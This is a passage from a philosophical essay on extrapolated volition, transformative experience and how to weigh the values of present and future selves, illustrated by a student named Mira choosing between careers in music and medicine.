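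Yudkowsky thought of the scheme as a first step. It had to work well enough to determine what people would want in its place, which might be a legislature, a different kind of AI or nothing at all. This is also why he began with humanity's collective wishes instead of granting each person her own. A collective process could hand over to an individual one, but separate individual processes couldn't rewrite the rules for how they interacted. Before starting the system permanently, the programmers might let a "Last Judge" look at the predicted outcome and approve or reject it. Yudkowsky was uneasy even about that, because an American of 1800 who saw the America of 2000 might have stopped it. Most abolitionists of the time, for example, would have recoiled from interracial marriage.

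Yudkowsky imagined coherent extrapolated volition as emergency first aid that would give humanity a breathing space to grow up, and he expected the process to replace itself. He thought it unlikely that there was a single moral theory for people to discover, so they would have to find the answer "the hard way, by making the decision". If several endpoints were each best by their own standards, he did not mind which one people reached. Critics often describe the scheme instead as an attempt to compute humanity's final values and then enforce them. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, a LessWrong post, compares a forager who wants to hunt well and become chief with the vegetarian mathematician he might have been in other circumstances. It concludes that there is no set of values the forager "really" wants, and that a powerful AI would draw people towards an artificial set of its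 own. This objection would be serious if the plan were to calculate one utility function and stop.

Some things would still be fixed at the start. The process would begin from the minds of people alive at the time, and the programmers' definition of "want" could determine which endpoint it reached. Yudkowsky guessed that the first successor might also limit later change with a bill of rights that bound every later system, even if humanity changed its mind. He refused to write such a bill himself because he thought that if he listed ten rights, he would get at least three wrong.

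The scheme also depends on people's wishes agreeing, and extrapolation may make them diverge. *CEV: coherence versus extrapolation*, another LessWrong post, asks readers to imagine a fundamentalist Christian, a Marxist, an extreme libertarian and a utilitarian. According to the post, their ideologies reveal little about whether they are polite to their neighbours and more about how they vote, but would decide nearly everything about how each would redesign the universe if they could. Each would then create a universe that the others would find hellish. The post suggests finding what people agree on before extrapolating.

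Yudkowsky had given reasons to expect the opposite. He argued that many disagreements rest on errors of fact, which knowledge would remove. He also argued that hostile groups want opposite things, so their hatreds cancel out, while the wishes of people who want everyone to do well reinforce one another. These reasons seem good for quarrels that rest on ignorance or enmity, but they are weaker for a disagreement like the one between the two future Miras, who know the same facts about hospitals and orchestras and have no ill will toward each other. Yudkowsky accepted that the process might yield nothing humanity could be said to want. He thought it should then fail visibly and safely instead of forcing an answer.

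### Whether one mind could compare every life

Extrapolating humanity's values presumably requires some idea of how to extrapolate one person's. In the 1990s several philosophers argued that it is impossible even for one person.

In a paper reviewed by Norlin (1995), Connie Rosati objects to full-information accounts. She argues that a person's good must connect with what she cares about, and that the wishes of her ideal adviser, a fully informed version of herself, may not. For example, a man may freely point out his friends' faults. To grasp how much this hurts them, his adviser must feel a sympathy for them that he lacks, and the man may then not care what the adviser wants. Similarly, someone who hates chocolate needn't order chocolate pie just because an imaginary version of him who loves it would like him to.

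Rosati also doubts that the adviser could exist. Choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream is easy because eating one does not change how you judge the other. Choosing between a life spent attending closely to other people's moods and one spent stubbornly ignoring them is different because each life cultivates feelings that the other stifles. An adviser who appreciated both from the inside would have to change character so completely between them that no settled personality would be left to prefer either. Mira's adviser would have to hear a symphony as the musician does and care about a diagnosis as the doctor does, then judge between the two lives as a different person from either.

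Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, concluded that the whole approach is unworkable. He thought that a person can judge some lives only by living them, and that living one can make her unfit to judge the next. The best remedy he could find was for the adviser, an idealized version of the person, to live each life in turn, forget it before starting another, and recover all the memories at the end. But remembering a musician's life along with a thousand others is very different from living it, so she may overlook what made it good when she gives her final verdict. The process might also drive her insane. Her verdict might change from one moment to the next, and it is unclear which moment should count. After experiencing perfection, she might decide that her ordinary counterpart would be better off dead, much as a healthy person might think death better than life with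 a severe brain injury.

David Velleman pointed out that words, pictures and metaphors can make the same facts vivid, and that different presentations may leave a person with different desires. If so, "fully and vividly informed" does not describe a single state of mind. Don Loeb worried that learning enough could take many lifetimes, and that each new piece of information might change the verdict again.

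Several of these objections depend on asking too much of the adviser. Mira can tell that either career would be better than ten years in prison without serving the sentence first, and an adviser who is sometimes wrong may still judge much better than she does. Norlin notes that Rosati's arguments apply if "fully informed" means knowing everything there is to know, but not if it means knowing everything the person herself is capable of knowing. Rosati also objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives and so cannot help her decide what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that her ideals are among those motives, so the adviser can take them into account.

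Instead of a single adviser, crazy88 and a co-author describe a parliament, adapted from an idea of Nick Bostrom's, in which many versions of a person vote and trade to reach a decision. Some start from different ages, and others have developed along different paths. No version has to live every life in turn, so none needs amnesia. A musician and a doctor could each speak for the life she has led. But the members might still look down on the ordinary person and vote for her death, and none could compare her own life with all the others.

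How much that matters depends on what the parliament is for. If its verdict defines what is good for Mira, an ignorant vote refutes the theory. But crazy88 and the co-author read Yudkowsky's proposal as a way of finding out roughly what people value, and such a method need only be good enough. This seems right, and it means extrapolation can be a practical aid. But the theory of value still has a problem, because a method can be roughly right only if there is a right answer for it to approximate.

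### Which ideal self to trust

Even if a well-informed adviser is possible, there may be many possible ones. Carlsmith illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary robot whose programmers have written "maximize paperclips" in a slot reserved for its utility function. They could make Clippy as intelligent as they liked and still check that the slot had not changed. People have no such slot to check, and according to idealizing subjectivism, a person's true values are whatever the right process produces. Nobody can therefore choose the process by checking that it preserves those values.

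No one can choose it for its accuracy either. Carlsmith cites the philosopher David Enoch's observation that we want a good watch because the time does not depend on what the watch shows. If the time were whatever your watch showed, you would have no reason to replace a weak battery. Likewise, if Mira's informed attitudes create the value of her two lives, it is hard to explain why she should inform them at all.

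The adviser may also be very strange. Joe Carlsmith points out that no human brain could hold full information, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's favourite world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something that present-day Joe has no concept for. Galaxy Joe describes it as a little like happiness and a little like abstract jazz, though probably not conscious. He insists that choosing a world of happy puppies playing in the grass instead would be a terrible mistake. He may have seen something precious, or he may have become an alien who started out as Joe. Few people would think that a galaxy-sized descendant of an ant had any authority over what the ant should value, and it isn't obvious what makes the human case different.

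Carlsmith thinks it quite possible that people who learn the same things in a different order end up with different values, so more information may not lead Mira to a single answer. Suppose an ideal process gives her both trainings in full. The first has its usual effect. The second moves her ratings only a third of the way towards those it would have produced alone, because by then she has an established outlook.

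| Order | After the first training | After both |
|---|---|---|
| Conservatory, then medicine | Music 9, medicine 2 | Music 7, medicine 4 |
| Medicine, then conservatory | Music 3, medicine 8 | Music 5, medicine 6 |

Both Miras have had the same two educations, but in different orders. One prefers music by three points and the other prefers medicine by one, and learning more facts might not make them agree. The result depends on how strongly the second training affects her. If it moved her halfway, both orders would end at music 6 and medicine 5. If it moved her two thirds of the way, the later training would decide which she preferred. The fourth row of her table may therefore need to become one row for each possible order of learning. How often real people's reflection depends on order like this is an empirical question.

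Mira could try to settle the order by asking which process she favours. Carlsmith sees three difficulties with this. First, she may be as torn about processes as she is about careers, and telling her to use the best process is like telling a group that disagrees about voting rules to hold a properly run vote. Second, it would give her opinions about how to reflect authority over her other attitudes without explaining why. Harriet wants her colleague to suffer and wants not to want it, and since both are desires, the theory must explain why the second should count for more. Third, it would mean that Mira could not be wrong about the process, although people clearly can be. A zealot, for example, might choose a process that kept him ignorant for ever.

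Mira's actual attitudes may not settle which process she should use, but choosing one that she would approve of afterward sets far too easy a test. A process that makes someone love paperclips also makes her grateful to whoever put her through it, because she now thinks it showed her how much paperclips matter. As Carlsmith writes, "Self-ratification is too cheap." A novel that turns its readers into egoists would pass, as would both of Mira's careers, which is how her difficulty began. Her later approval would show that the training worked on her, but it wouldn't show whether that training was a sound education or effective brainwashing.

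Further checks do not obviously help. Suppose ten copies of Mira reflect for a thousand years, and ten more copies check each step of their reasoning. We could always add more copies, more years or another layer of checking. A scientist who adds checks can hope to get closer to the truth, and can stop when the remaining error is small. But on idealizing subjectivism there is no truth apart from the process, so any stopping point looks arbitrary unless the answers happen to stop changing.

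### How far the replies go

Galaxy Joe is alarming partly because he appears all at once. A cautious person could move towards him in small steps, taking each one only if their current self approved. Mira might begin by sleeping well and reading more about both careers, then let that slightly wiser self decide how to continue. Yudkowsky suggested a similar way to define wisdom. You can ask what definition you would choose if you knew more, then ask the self who chose it to improve on it. You can't start by asking what you would choose if you were wiser, because you haven't yet said what "wiser" means. He compared this gradual approach to climbing a mountain from the foothills, since nothing can lift you straight to the top.

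Small steps answer the objection from self-ratification better than a single leap does, because Mira has to approve each change before it happens. They also let her stop while she still understands what is happening. But a long series of changes she approves can lead to an outcome she would reject if she saw the whole change at once. Suppose a concert raises her rating for music from 5.4 to 5.6 and lowers her rating for medicine from 5.6 to 5.4. She now prefers music, but by her earlier ratings music is only 0.2 of a point worse than medicine, and a pleasant evening could make up for that. Thirty such evenings could take her from her present ratings most of the way to the musician's, and a series of pleasant mornings on the wards could take her just as smoothly in the other direction.

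Mixing the two kinds of experience would make their order matter very little, but somebody would have to choose the proportions, which would affect the result. In the simple model above, suppose Mira alternated between tiny doses of music and medicine, and each dose moved her ratings a small fraction of the way towards those that kind of experience would lead to on its own. Her ratings would settle near music 6 and medicine 5, whichever experience came first. With two doses of medicine for every dose of music, they would settle near music 5 and medicine 6.

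Another hope is that most ideal selves agree about a good deal, though not everything. Carlsmith allows that few of the selves he might become would want to eat as many bricks as possible or fill the universe with helium. That is enough to say that devoting his life to eating bricks would be a mistake for him. Likewise, if Mira's uncle offers her a job in his insurance office and every version of her that she can plausibly imagine would hate it, she can decline without knowing which version is ideal. This reply fits Yudkowsky's view that distant selves should find it easier to forbid than to command. But it doesn't help Mira choose between music and medicine, because her ideal selves disagree about that.

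Some defenders of extrapolation would have Mira consult the whole tree of possible reflections instead of following one branch. She would consider what each possible self concluded and how it got there, and the selves could consider one another's conclusions too. The Mira who studied music first would learn that she would have preferred medicine had she studied in the other order, and this might shake her confidence, as Betty's discovery about her friend would shake hers. No single order would then have special authority. A similar reply to *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* is that if values depend on many circumstances, the facts about them are complicated but still exist. In the U_h notation, there is a fact about which function each history h would produce. This answers the charge that the forager has no extrapolated values at all, but he still wouldn't know how much weight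 to give the mathematician he might have been. Mira would also need to know how many branches there are of each kind and whether more common ones should count for more. In practice nobody can draw the tree, though she could talk to a few musicians and doctors who came to their work by different routes.

Carlsmith also considers the reply that philosophers should accept some vagueness. Some people are bald even though no exact number of hairs makes a person bald, and "what Mira would want on reflection" may be a useful phrase even if it has no exact meaning. This reply answers the demand for a perfect definition, and probably the worry about always adding one more layer of checking. It helps less when the decision itself falls within the vague region. Mira can't leave the question undecided, as we can with borderline cases of baldness, because she has to accept one of her two places before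 it lapses.

Carlsmith concludes that reflection cannot fully determine what people should value, and that people must partly create their values. A friend of his was distressed that his ideal self might be like Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith replies that the friend is free to reject that self. What the friend would become under certain conditions is one more fact about the world, and he still has to decide how to respond to it.

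Imaginary advisers can still be useful. Carlsmith sometimes imagines a ghost of himself that has unlimited patience and can travel anywhere in space and time, but is not much cleverer than he is. He trusts it a great deal, partly because it is so ordinary. If he lets the ghost copy itself, modify its own mind and found a civilisation, he trusts it less as it grows stranger. Eventually, it seems to him that there is no answer to whether the ghost has gone wrong until he decides on one.

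A defender of extrapolation may object that Mira asked for guidance and that "choose" gives her little. If no standard governs her choice, it may be no better than a coin toss. Carlsmith admits that he has no worked-out reply, but he expects that a choice that creates a value at least won't leave the chooser indifferent, as a coin toss would. But someone who has just left the conservatory or swallowed a pill isn't indifferent either, so this can't show that Mira chose well. She can still use reflection to correct her mistakes about both careers and to rule out what none of her likely selves would want. She would then have two well-informed advisers who disagree, and she would have to decide how much say to give each.

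## The case for weighing present and future selves

To decide how much weight to give the musician and the doctor she might become, Mira has to know how each would rate her two possible lives. Her table lists these ratings, but no real student has one. The philosopher L. A. Paul argued in her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* that, for many of life's largest decisions, nobody can know these ratings beforehand.

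### Choosing a life one cannot imagine

Her *Précis of “Transformative Experience”* (2019) begins with Dracula offering you the chance to become a vampire, tonight or never. His followers think the choice is easy. A friend who has already accepted admits that drinking blood seemed disgusting at first, but he is sure you will be very happy. He can't explain why, because only a vampire can understand what is good about it. You may also wonder how far to trust him, since Dracula's bite may have changed what he wants.

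Paul thinks that becoming a parent is often a choice of the same kind. Someone without children cannot know what the bond with her own child will feel like, just as someone who has never seen colour cannot learn from a description what the sky looks like. Having a child also changes what people care about. Some parents get roughly the life they expected, and some find that the joys do not make up for the difficulties. Others are astonished by their new life but welcome it because becoming a parent has changed them. Pettigrew struggled for over a decade to decide whether to adopt. He valued time with his friends more than time with a child, but he had watched some of his friends become parents and come to value time with their children more.

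Paul calls an experience transformative if you cannot know what it is like until you have it and it also changes something central to what you care about. Each feature is a problem for expected utility theory. If Mira cannot know what a musician's life is like, she has no utility to multiply by a probability. If that life will change her values, she also has to decide whether to use her utilities from before or after the change.

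These difficulties can arise separately. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives Paul's example of durian, a fruit that reportedly smells like dead rats and that people either love or despise. Your first bite teaches you something no description could, but it probably doesn't change your values. Aneri's police training might change her values even if she had grown up among police officers and knew exactly what the work was like.

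Paul keeps expected utility theory but bases the choice on how much you want to find out how good the new life will be. You know this even if you don't know the answer. On her view, if you accept the new life, "you choose it in order to discover who you'll become", and if you would rather not find out, you can rationally decline.

*Choosing to be changed* objects that the wish for discovery should often count for little. Julia, a doctor in a small English town, is wondering whether to work in a hospital in a war-torn part of Syria. She cannot tell what the work will be like or how it will change her, but she values helping people in need, which is a good reason to go. Paul accepts that people can have such reasons, but her advice is for those who want to choose by what each life would be like. Pettigrew thinks her advice leaves out too much even for them. He compares considering only the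 value of discovery to considering only how beautiful each life would be.

The advice doesn't help Mira much either, because she would make a discovery whichever place she accepted. Curiosity is also one of her present values. If she chooses the conservatory out of curiosity, she is still deciding by what she values now, whatever the musician thinks of curiosity.

### What testimony and probability can settle

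Several philosophers reply that people can find out more beforehand than Paul allows. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Elizabeth Harman's view that someone who has cared for a much younger sibling, or watched a close friend become a parent, already has some evidence about parenthood. Paul answers that if Harman had learned enough from this, becoming a parent would not have been transformative for her. This answer preserves Paul's definition, but fewer decisions will fit it.

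Another reply is that Mira only needs to know how good a life would be, and other people may be able to tell her that even if they can't describe what the life is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, and you would have a good reason to look even though nobody can say what the experience is like.

Where people's reports differ, one can use probabilities. Pettigrew supposes that 30 per cent of parents rate being a parent at −12, 60 per cent rate it at 3 and 10 per cent rate it at 10. If he knew nothing else, he could treat these as the chances that he would give it each rating himself:

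0.3 × (−12) + 0.6 × 3 + 0.1 × 10 = −0.8

If Pettigrew rated life without children at 0, he should not apply to adopt. The philosopher Sarah Moss objects that a person may not be typical. Pettigrew is moderately anxious, for example, and anxious parents may give quite different ratings. He replies that he can include this doubt in the calculation by considering how anxious parents' ratings might differ and how likely each possibility is.

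Paul also objects that someone who chose this way would be letting "Big Data" settle her future instead of choosing for herself. Pettigrew answers that he consults other parents because their ratings are evidence of what his own would be. This seems right, since a diner can ask the waiter how spicy a dish is without giving up her own tastes.

These replies do much to solve the problem of ignorance, but much less to address the change in values. Randell (2023), in *The Value of Risk in Transformative Experience*, therefore treats the use of probabilities as only half of a solution. Even with the perfect testimony assumed in her table, Mira doesn't know whether to choose medicine, which she prefers today, or music, which would end up with the higher rating. Similarly, if a survey found that every vampire was delighted, you would know how you would feel after the bite, but you might still find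 the prospect repellent and suspect that the bite had produced the delight.

### The nobleman's promise

Even if Mira knows how her values will change, she still has to decide which self's values should count. In *Later selves and moral principles*, Parfit (1973) imagines a young nineteenth-century Russian who expects to inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document, revocable only with his wife's consent, that will give the land away automatically. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later asks her to. "If I lose these ideals," he tells her, "I want you to think that I cease to exist." By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he asks her to let him revoke the document.

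Normally, the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. A smoker who once asked you never to give him cigarettes may be an exception, because addiction impairs his judgment. The middle-aged landowner's judgment is unimpaired, yet his wife may feel that giving in would betray the young man she married. Parfit thinks her feeling makes sense if she made her promise to an earlier self, for whom the older man cannot speak.

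Parfit compares a person's life to the history of a nation. Historians divide Russia's history into the Empire and the Soviet Union because so much changed between them, although in another sense it was one country throughout. Memories, intentions and character traits connect the parts of a person's life, and where these connections are weak, we can speak of one self giving way to another. He claims that this makes the wife's reasons more plausible, not that it proves she must keep her promise.

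The idea of separate selves can also support the older man. If he is almost a different person, the young socialist was giving away someone else's inheritance. Many readers probably side with the young man partly because they sympathise with the peasants. If a young miser who feared becoming generous made his wife promise to block any gift to the poor, few people would want her to keep that promise.

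Pettigrew describes a more evenly balanced case. Fernando's pension scheme offers to give a tenth of his pension to effective charities once he retires, and he cannot reverse the decision later. He would like to accept, but he knows that by the time he retires he will prefer to give the money to his children. Both wishes are decent and neither rests on a mistake, so it is hard to see why either the present or the future Fernando should decide alone.

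### Adding up the selves

Bykvist proposes that a person should judge each life by how she would feel about it while leading it. This works best where regret is unavoidable. Pettigrew describes Cheragh, who has had a novel in mind for five years. If she writes it, her literary standards will rise, the book will fall short of them, and she will wish she had never bothered. If she doesn't, her standards will stay as they are and she will wish she had written it. Suppose that if she wrote it, she would rate her life 6 and the life without the novel 7. If she never wrote it, she would rate her life 4 and the life with the novel 8. On Bykvist's proposal, she compares the 6 with the 4 and writes the book. She ignores the other two numbers because they rate lives she would not be leading.

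Pettigrew, who thinks Bykvist's paper comes closest to his own project, also rates each life by the selves who belong to it. But he includes the self who is making the choice, and sometimes earlier selves too. His rule is to choose the option a with the highest value of

V(a) = Σₛ P(s | a) × [α₁U₁(s) + α₂U₂(s) + … + αₙUₙ(s)]

Here s is one complete way things might go, including how the person's values would develop. P(s | a) is how likely she now thinks s is if she chooses a. U₁(s) to Uₙ(s) are the utilities that her selves at different times in s would assign to s, and α₁ to αₙ are the weights on those selves. The weights are never negative, add up to 1, and may vary with s. The rule averages utilities but not beliefs, because her present beliefs, if she has formed them sensibly, already take account of what her earlier selves knew.

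Suppose Mira is certain how each training would change her, and considers only her present self, with weight w, and the self she would become, with weight 1 − w. Her options then score:

- Music: 5w + 9(1 − w) = 9 − 4w
- Medicine: 6w + 8(1 − w) = 8 − 2w

The conservatory and medical school tie at w = 0.5, where both score 7. She should go to the conservatory if her present self counts for less than half, and to medical school if it counts for more. Setting w to 1 gives the same verdict as keeping her values fixed, and setting it to 0 gives Bykvist's verdict.

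The result also depends on how sure she is that she will change. If there is a 25 per cent chance that the conservatory would not change her tastes, and she would still rate music at 5, then music scores 0.75 × (9 − 4w) + 0.25 × 5 = 8 − 3w. This is below medicine's 8 − 2w unless her present self has no weight.

Pettigrew argues that Mira should take a weighted average, rather than a median or some other compromise, because a compromise should be no further than necessary from the views it combines. Plot each self's ratings of music and medicine as a point on a graph, with Mira now at (5, 6) and the musician at (9, 2). The compromise (7, 6) splits the difference on music and keeps today's rating of medicine, but (6, 5) is closer to both selves. Pettigrew proves that for any compromise that is not a weighted average, another is closer to every self, and that this is never true of a weighted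 average. The proof uses straight-line distance to measure disagreement, a choice he derives from five further conditions. It leaves the weights open, since every point on the line between the two Miras meets his requirement.

### Whether the selves share a scale

The weighted sum relies on the common scale that Mira's table assumes. If we added 2 to every rating the doctor gives, her preferences would stay the same, but medicine would score 6w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 4w, one point more than music for any w. When a fixed group of people votes, adding 2 to all of one member's ratings raises every option's total by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change. Here it raises only medicine's score, because the doctor will exist only if Mira chooses medicine.

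Pettigrew rejects an obvious remedy, which is to give every self's worst life a 0 and her best a 10, as we have been doing in reading Mira's table. He imagines Michael, who keeps thinking up more horrifying ways for life to go. Each new horror becomes his worst outcome and raises the utility of everything above it, including a lemon ice cream, although he likes the ice cream no more than before. Similarly, a musician who imagined an even more glorious career would have to lower her own 9, even if she enjoyed her work as much as before.

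He also rejects using something the person values equally before and after the change. Aneri might say she likes chocolate ice cream as much as ever, but a full description of any outcome in which she eats it includes her job, which she now values differently.

Pettigrew's own solution compares changes in a person's ratings with the gaps between her old ratings. Suppose Mira now rates teaching music in a school at 1, being a musician at 5, and medicine at 6. If she becomes a musician, she may be able to say that her regard for being a musician has risen by as much as she used to prefer it to teaching. That gap was 4 points, so her new rating is 5 + 4 = 9. If she can also say that her regard for medicine has fallen by the same amount, her new rating of medicine is 6 − 4 = 2. Two judgments like these are enough to fix the zero and the unit of her scale as a musician.

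He considers it reasonable to ask this of people. But the musician must remember how strongly she used to feel about lives she now sees very differently, and Mira needs the answer before she becomes a musician. She could ask musicians who once hesitated as she does, but their memories may be no better. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Paul also doubts that such comparisons are reliable, and research on how disabled people judge their own welfare suggests that they are difficult.

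Randell questions how each self's scale is constructed. Measuring utilities by lotteries assumes that a chance is valuable only for its possible outcomes. But mountaineers would value a climb differently if it were perfectly safe. If part of what attracts Mira to the conservatory is that she might fail there, her rating of a guaranteed career in music will omit that attraction.

Rough comparisons may still be good enough when the differences are large. In Pettigrew's version of Aneri's choice, she rates police work 3 now and 10 after training, and conservation work 5 throughout. Police work then scores higher overall if her present self gets less than five sevenths of the weight. If she would rate it only 5.5 after training, it scores higher only if her present self gets less than a fifth. Mira rates being a musician 9 and being a doctor 8, and she would be rash to trust a one-point difference.

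### Setting the weights

Pettigrew offers considerations that a person might find useful in setting the weights, but he finds hardly any rule that every rational person must follow. The main consideration comes from Parfit, who thinks we can reasonably care more about the selves to whom we are more strongly connected. Someone might want a treat to go to her closest friend rather than a stranger, and for the same reason might want it to go to her self next week rather than her self in thirty years.

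The risk of dying first explains only a little of this preference. If someone values each block of chocolate equally but would rather have one today than two next week, she would have to think she had a 50 per cent chance of dying within the week for that risk to be her whole reason.

Arif Ahmed objects that weights based on connection leave a person open to exploitation. Some memories fade within minutes and others last for years, so connections weaken quickly at first and then more slowly. The weights therefore don't fall at a constant rate, which Strotz showed is necessary for consistent plans. Pettigrew agrees that such a person will usually be exploitable but denies that this makes her irrational. His reply is easier to accept if she can foresee the reversals and plan around them, as Mira did with the dealer.

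Shared values are another kind of connection, and by this measure Mira is closer to the doctor. Medical training would move each of her ratings by 2 points, whereas the conservatory would move each by 4. If she therefore gives the doctor a weight of 0.6 and the musician 0.3, with the rest in each case going to her present self, medicine scores 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 8 = 7.2 and music scores 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 9 = 6.2. If the musician's weight were also 0.6, music would win by 7.4 to 7.2. Weighting by shared values thus restores much of the case for keeping values fixed, because the more a choice would change Mira, the less weight she gives to the person it would produce.

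A change can transform you so much that you no longer receive its benefits. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the philosopher Rebecca Chan applies a similar idea to Pascal's wager, the argument that an infinite reward in heaven makes it prudent to try to believe in God. If faith would turn you into somebody else for the purposes of self-interest, the reward would not go to you.

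Paul objects that the whole approach treats a person's future selves as if they were other people. The objection has some force against Pettigrew's reasons for unequal weights. If the musician is simply Mira in ten years, discounting her happiness because her tastes have changed is odd. But Mira can use the sum without thinking of her later selves as other people. She only has to accept that both her present and later wishes give her reasons to act.

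A more practical worry is that she can choose a weight to suit the answer she wants. If she wants to play, she may decide that 0.45 feels right. Still, if she trusts the numbers in her table and gives both later selves the same weight, she only has to decide whether her present self should count for more than half, rather than settle on an exact w.

### Whether past selves count

The philosopher Richard Brandt thought it would be strange for someone to decide what to do partly by what he wanted ten years ago. Another philosopher, Richard Hare, had wanted to be an engine driver as a small boy. He asked whether he should have given that wish any weight if someone had offered him the job when he was about to begin a doctorate in Greek literature. Most people would probably say no.

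Pettigrew thinks the answer can differ when an earlier self made sacrifices. In his example, Blandine wanted for years to be a musician. She gave up time with her friends to practise, and she studied hard at school so that she could support herself. Two weeks ago, she lost interest in music and became committed to particle physics. She now has an offer to study it, which she would not have received without those years of work. Pettigrew compares her with Roshni, whose late grandmother gave up her own pastimes to teach her and hoped she would go to university. Roshni could reasonably let that hope influence her, and he thinks Blandine can treat her earlier ambition the same way.

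Pettigrew argues that people who have justly benefited from certain sacrifices have a duty to give some weight to the wishes of those who made them, including their own past selves. Robert Nozick objected to principles of this kind, arguing that nobody can throw a book into your house and then demand payment for it. Pettigrew replies that nearly every political system, including the one Nozick favoured, enforces some duties that people never agreed to, such as respecting other people's property.

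Even a small weight on a past self can change a close decision. Suppose that at twelve Mira rated music 9 and medicine 1, and practised the violin before school every day. If she gives her twelve-year-old self a weight of 0.1, her present self 0.6 and her later self 0.3, music wins by 6.6 to 6.1. If she leaves out her twelve-year-old self and keeps the other two weights in proportion, medicine wins by about 6.7 to 6.3. The argument from sacrifice is weaker if her parents made her practise, and it is unclear how long a debt to a past self should last. Blandine might reasonably feel she had repaid hers after a few years in the band.

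### Becoming easy to please

Suppose someone offers Mira a pill that would make her delight in staring at a wall for the rest of her life. She rates that life 0 now and would rate it 10 afterwards, so it scores 0w + 10(1 − w) = 10 − 10w.

| Weight on present Mira (w) | Music | Medicine | Pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 8 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 8.6 | 7.8 | 9 |
| 1/6 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 8.3 |
| 0.5 | 7 | 7 | 5 |
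| 1 | 5 | 6 | 0 |

The pill beats music, and therefore both careers, whenever w is below 1/6. Mira could easily give her present self such a low weight. If she expects to live another sixty years and counts every year equally, her present self gets only 1/60. Pettigrew does not require equal weights, because they could leave a person alienated from her own decisions. The pill is an extreme example of how that might happen.

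The problem also affects more ordinary choices, since people can come to want only what is within their reach. Philosophers call these adaptive preferences. In *Nudging for changing selves*, Pettigrew (2022) discusses a similar difficulty for governments that steer people's choices and rely on their approval afterwards. If the steering changes people's values, they may approve of it only because their values have changed.

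However, later gladness about a choice gives it no advantage in the weighted sum if the person would be just as glad about the alternative. Pettigrew describes Deborah, who has decided to have a baby but has a virus. If she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there will be no such risk. She knows that if she conceives now, she will love that child and be glad she didn't wait, but she would love the other child too. Suppose she now rates conceiving at once 2 and waiting 8, and would rate her life 10 after either. If her present self has weight w, conceiving now scores 10 − 8w and waiting scores 10 − 2w. Her future ratings are equal, so her present preference decides, and she should wait unless her present self has no weight at all.

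Her case is easy because the later ratings are equal, but with the pill they favour the wall. If Mira's present self has a weight of 0.2, she refuses the pill, but only by 8.2 to 8. Had the conservatory raised her rating of music to 8.5 instead of 9, she would have taken it. That margin seems far too small. Most people would not think a slightly less satisfying career in music makes it sensible to spend sixty years looking at a wall.

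Pettigrew's idea that weights can reflect shared values would help here. The woman at the wall has almost nothing in common with Mira. If she gets a weight of 0.05, her life scores only 0.5, and no drug could make her happy enough for that life to score highest. But a person may also have little in common with a later self whom she would be right to become. Someone brought up to despise foreigners might one day have close friends among them, and weighting by shared values would give that later self very little weight.

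The same thing can happen on a smaller scale even when a person wants to change. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything and thinks joking is a waste of time. But he wishes he were a little more like his friend Gail, who strikes a better balance, and he is sure that spending more time with her would change him. If a future self's weight depends on how far it shares his present values, the self he hopes to become gets less weight the closer it is to Gail's outlook. Pereira's *Transformative Experiences* summarises Agnes Callard's alternative, which would let Giang act on a value he does not yet fully grasp.

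## The case for aspiring to values one only partly grasps

Giang cannot wholeheartedly endorse the value of joking yet, because if he could, he would already have it. But when he watches Gail make people laugh, he can see that there is something good in what she does. Callard (2017), in *Liberal Education and the Possibility of Valuational Progress*, argues that people can rationally work to acquire a value they do not yet hold, provided they have begun to see what is good about it and know that they only partly understand it. She calls this work aspiration. The self Giang hopes to become is then the standard he is trying to meet, rather than one of several selves whose preferences he must weigh.

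### Learning to care about something new

Callard adapts an account of valuing from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler. To value something is to believe that it is good, to have feelings that depend on how it fares, to treat it as a source of reasons to act, and to think these responses appropriate. Callard believes that opera is valuable but does not care much about it. It would make sense for her mother, who does care about it, to travel to Bayreuth at great expense to hear opera, but people who know Callard would be mystified if she went. Mira may be in a similar position. She can be convinced that music deserves a lifetime's work and still care about it less than a musician does, and further argument is unlikely to make her care as much.

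People often change themselves to serve values they already have. Callard was a vegetarian when she visited her extended family in Hungary, and came to think that refusing their meat dishes made her a bad guest. Since a good guest enjoys the food, she set out to like meat as well as eat it. She calls this self-cultivation. Her tastes changed, but she valued hospitality throughout and could say beforehand exactly what she would gain.

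Becoming a classicist was different, because when she began graduate study at Berkeley she could only have said that she wanted something vague like "a fulfilling life". She worked through thousands of pages of translation, wrote Greek prose in the style of Herodotus, and learned Italian so that she could go to Rome to speak Latin. She was trying to learn what was good about Classics and to come to care about it. Her fictional example is Bill, who has never been a fan of classical music but takes a class, listens to a piece every night before bed and buys a subscription to the symphony. He doesn't expect this to relieve his stress or impress anybody, and it takes time and money from things he already enjoys.

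A self-cultivator keeps the same utility function and changes whatever stops her from doing well by it. An aspirant is trying to acquire a different one, and the effort will often score poorly on her present function. Mira's wish to love an art as musicians do, which earlier added two points to the summer course, could be either. She is cultivating herself if she wants to be a well-rounded person, in which case painting might do as well as music, and aspiring if music in particular attracts her.

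Callard discusses a similar case from the philosopher David Schmidtz. Kate wants to do something with her life, settles on surgery, and comes to value medicine for its own sake. The puzzle is how she got from the vague aim to the particular one. If she picked medicine at random, it is hard to call the change her own work. If she picked it because it suited desires she already had, she has only found a means of satisfying them. Callard suggests that Kate could have settled on medicine by gradually coming to see what is good about it.

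### Two students in a music class

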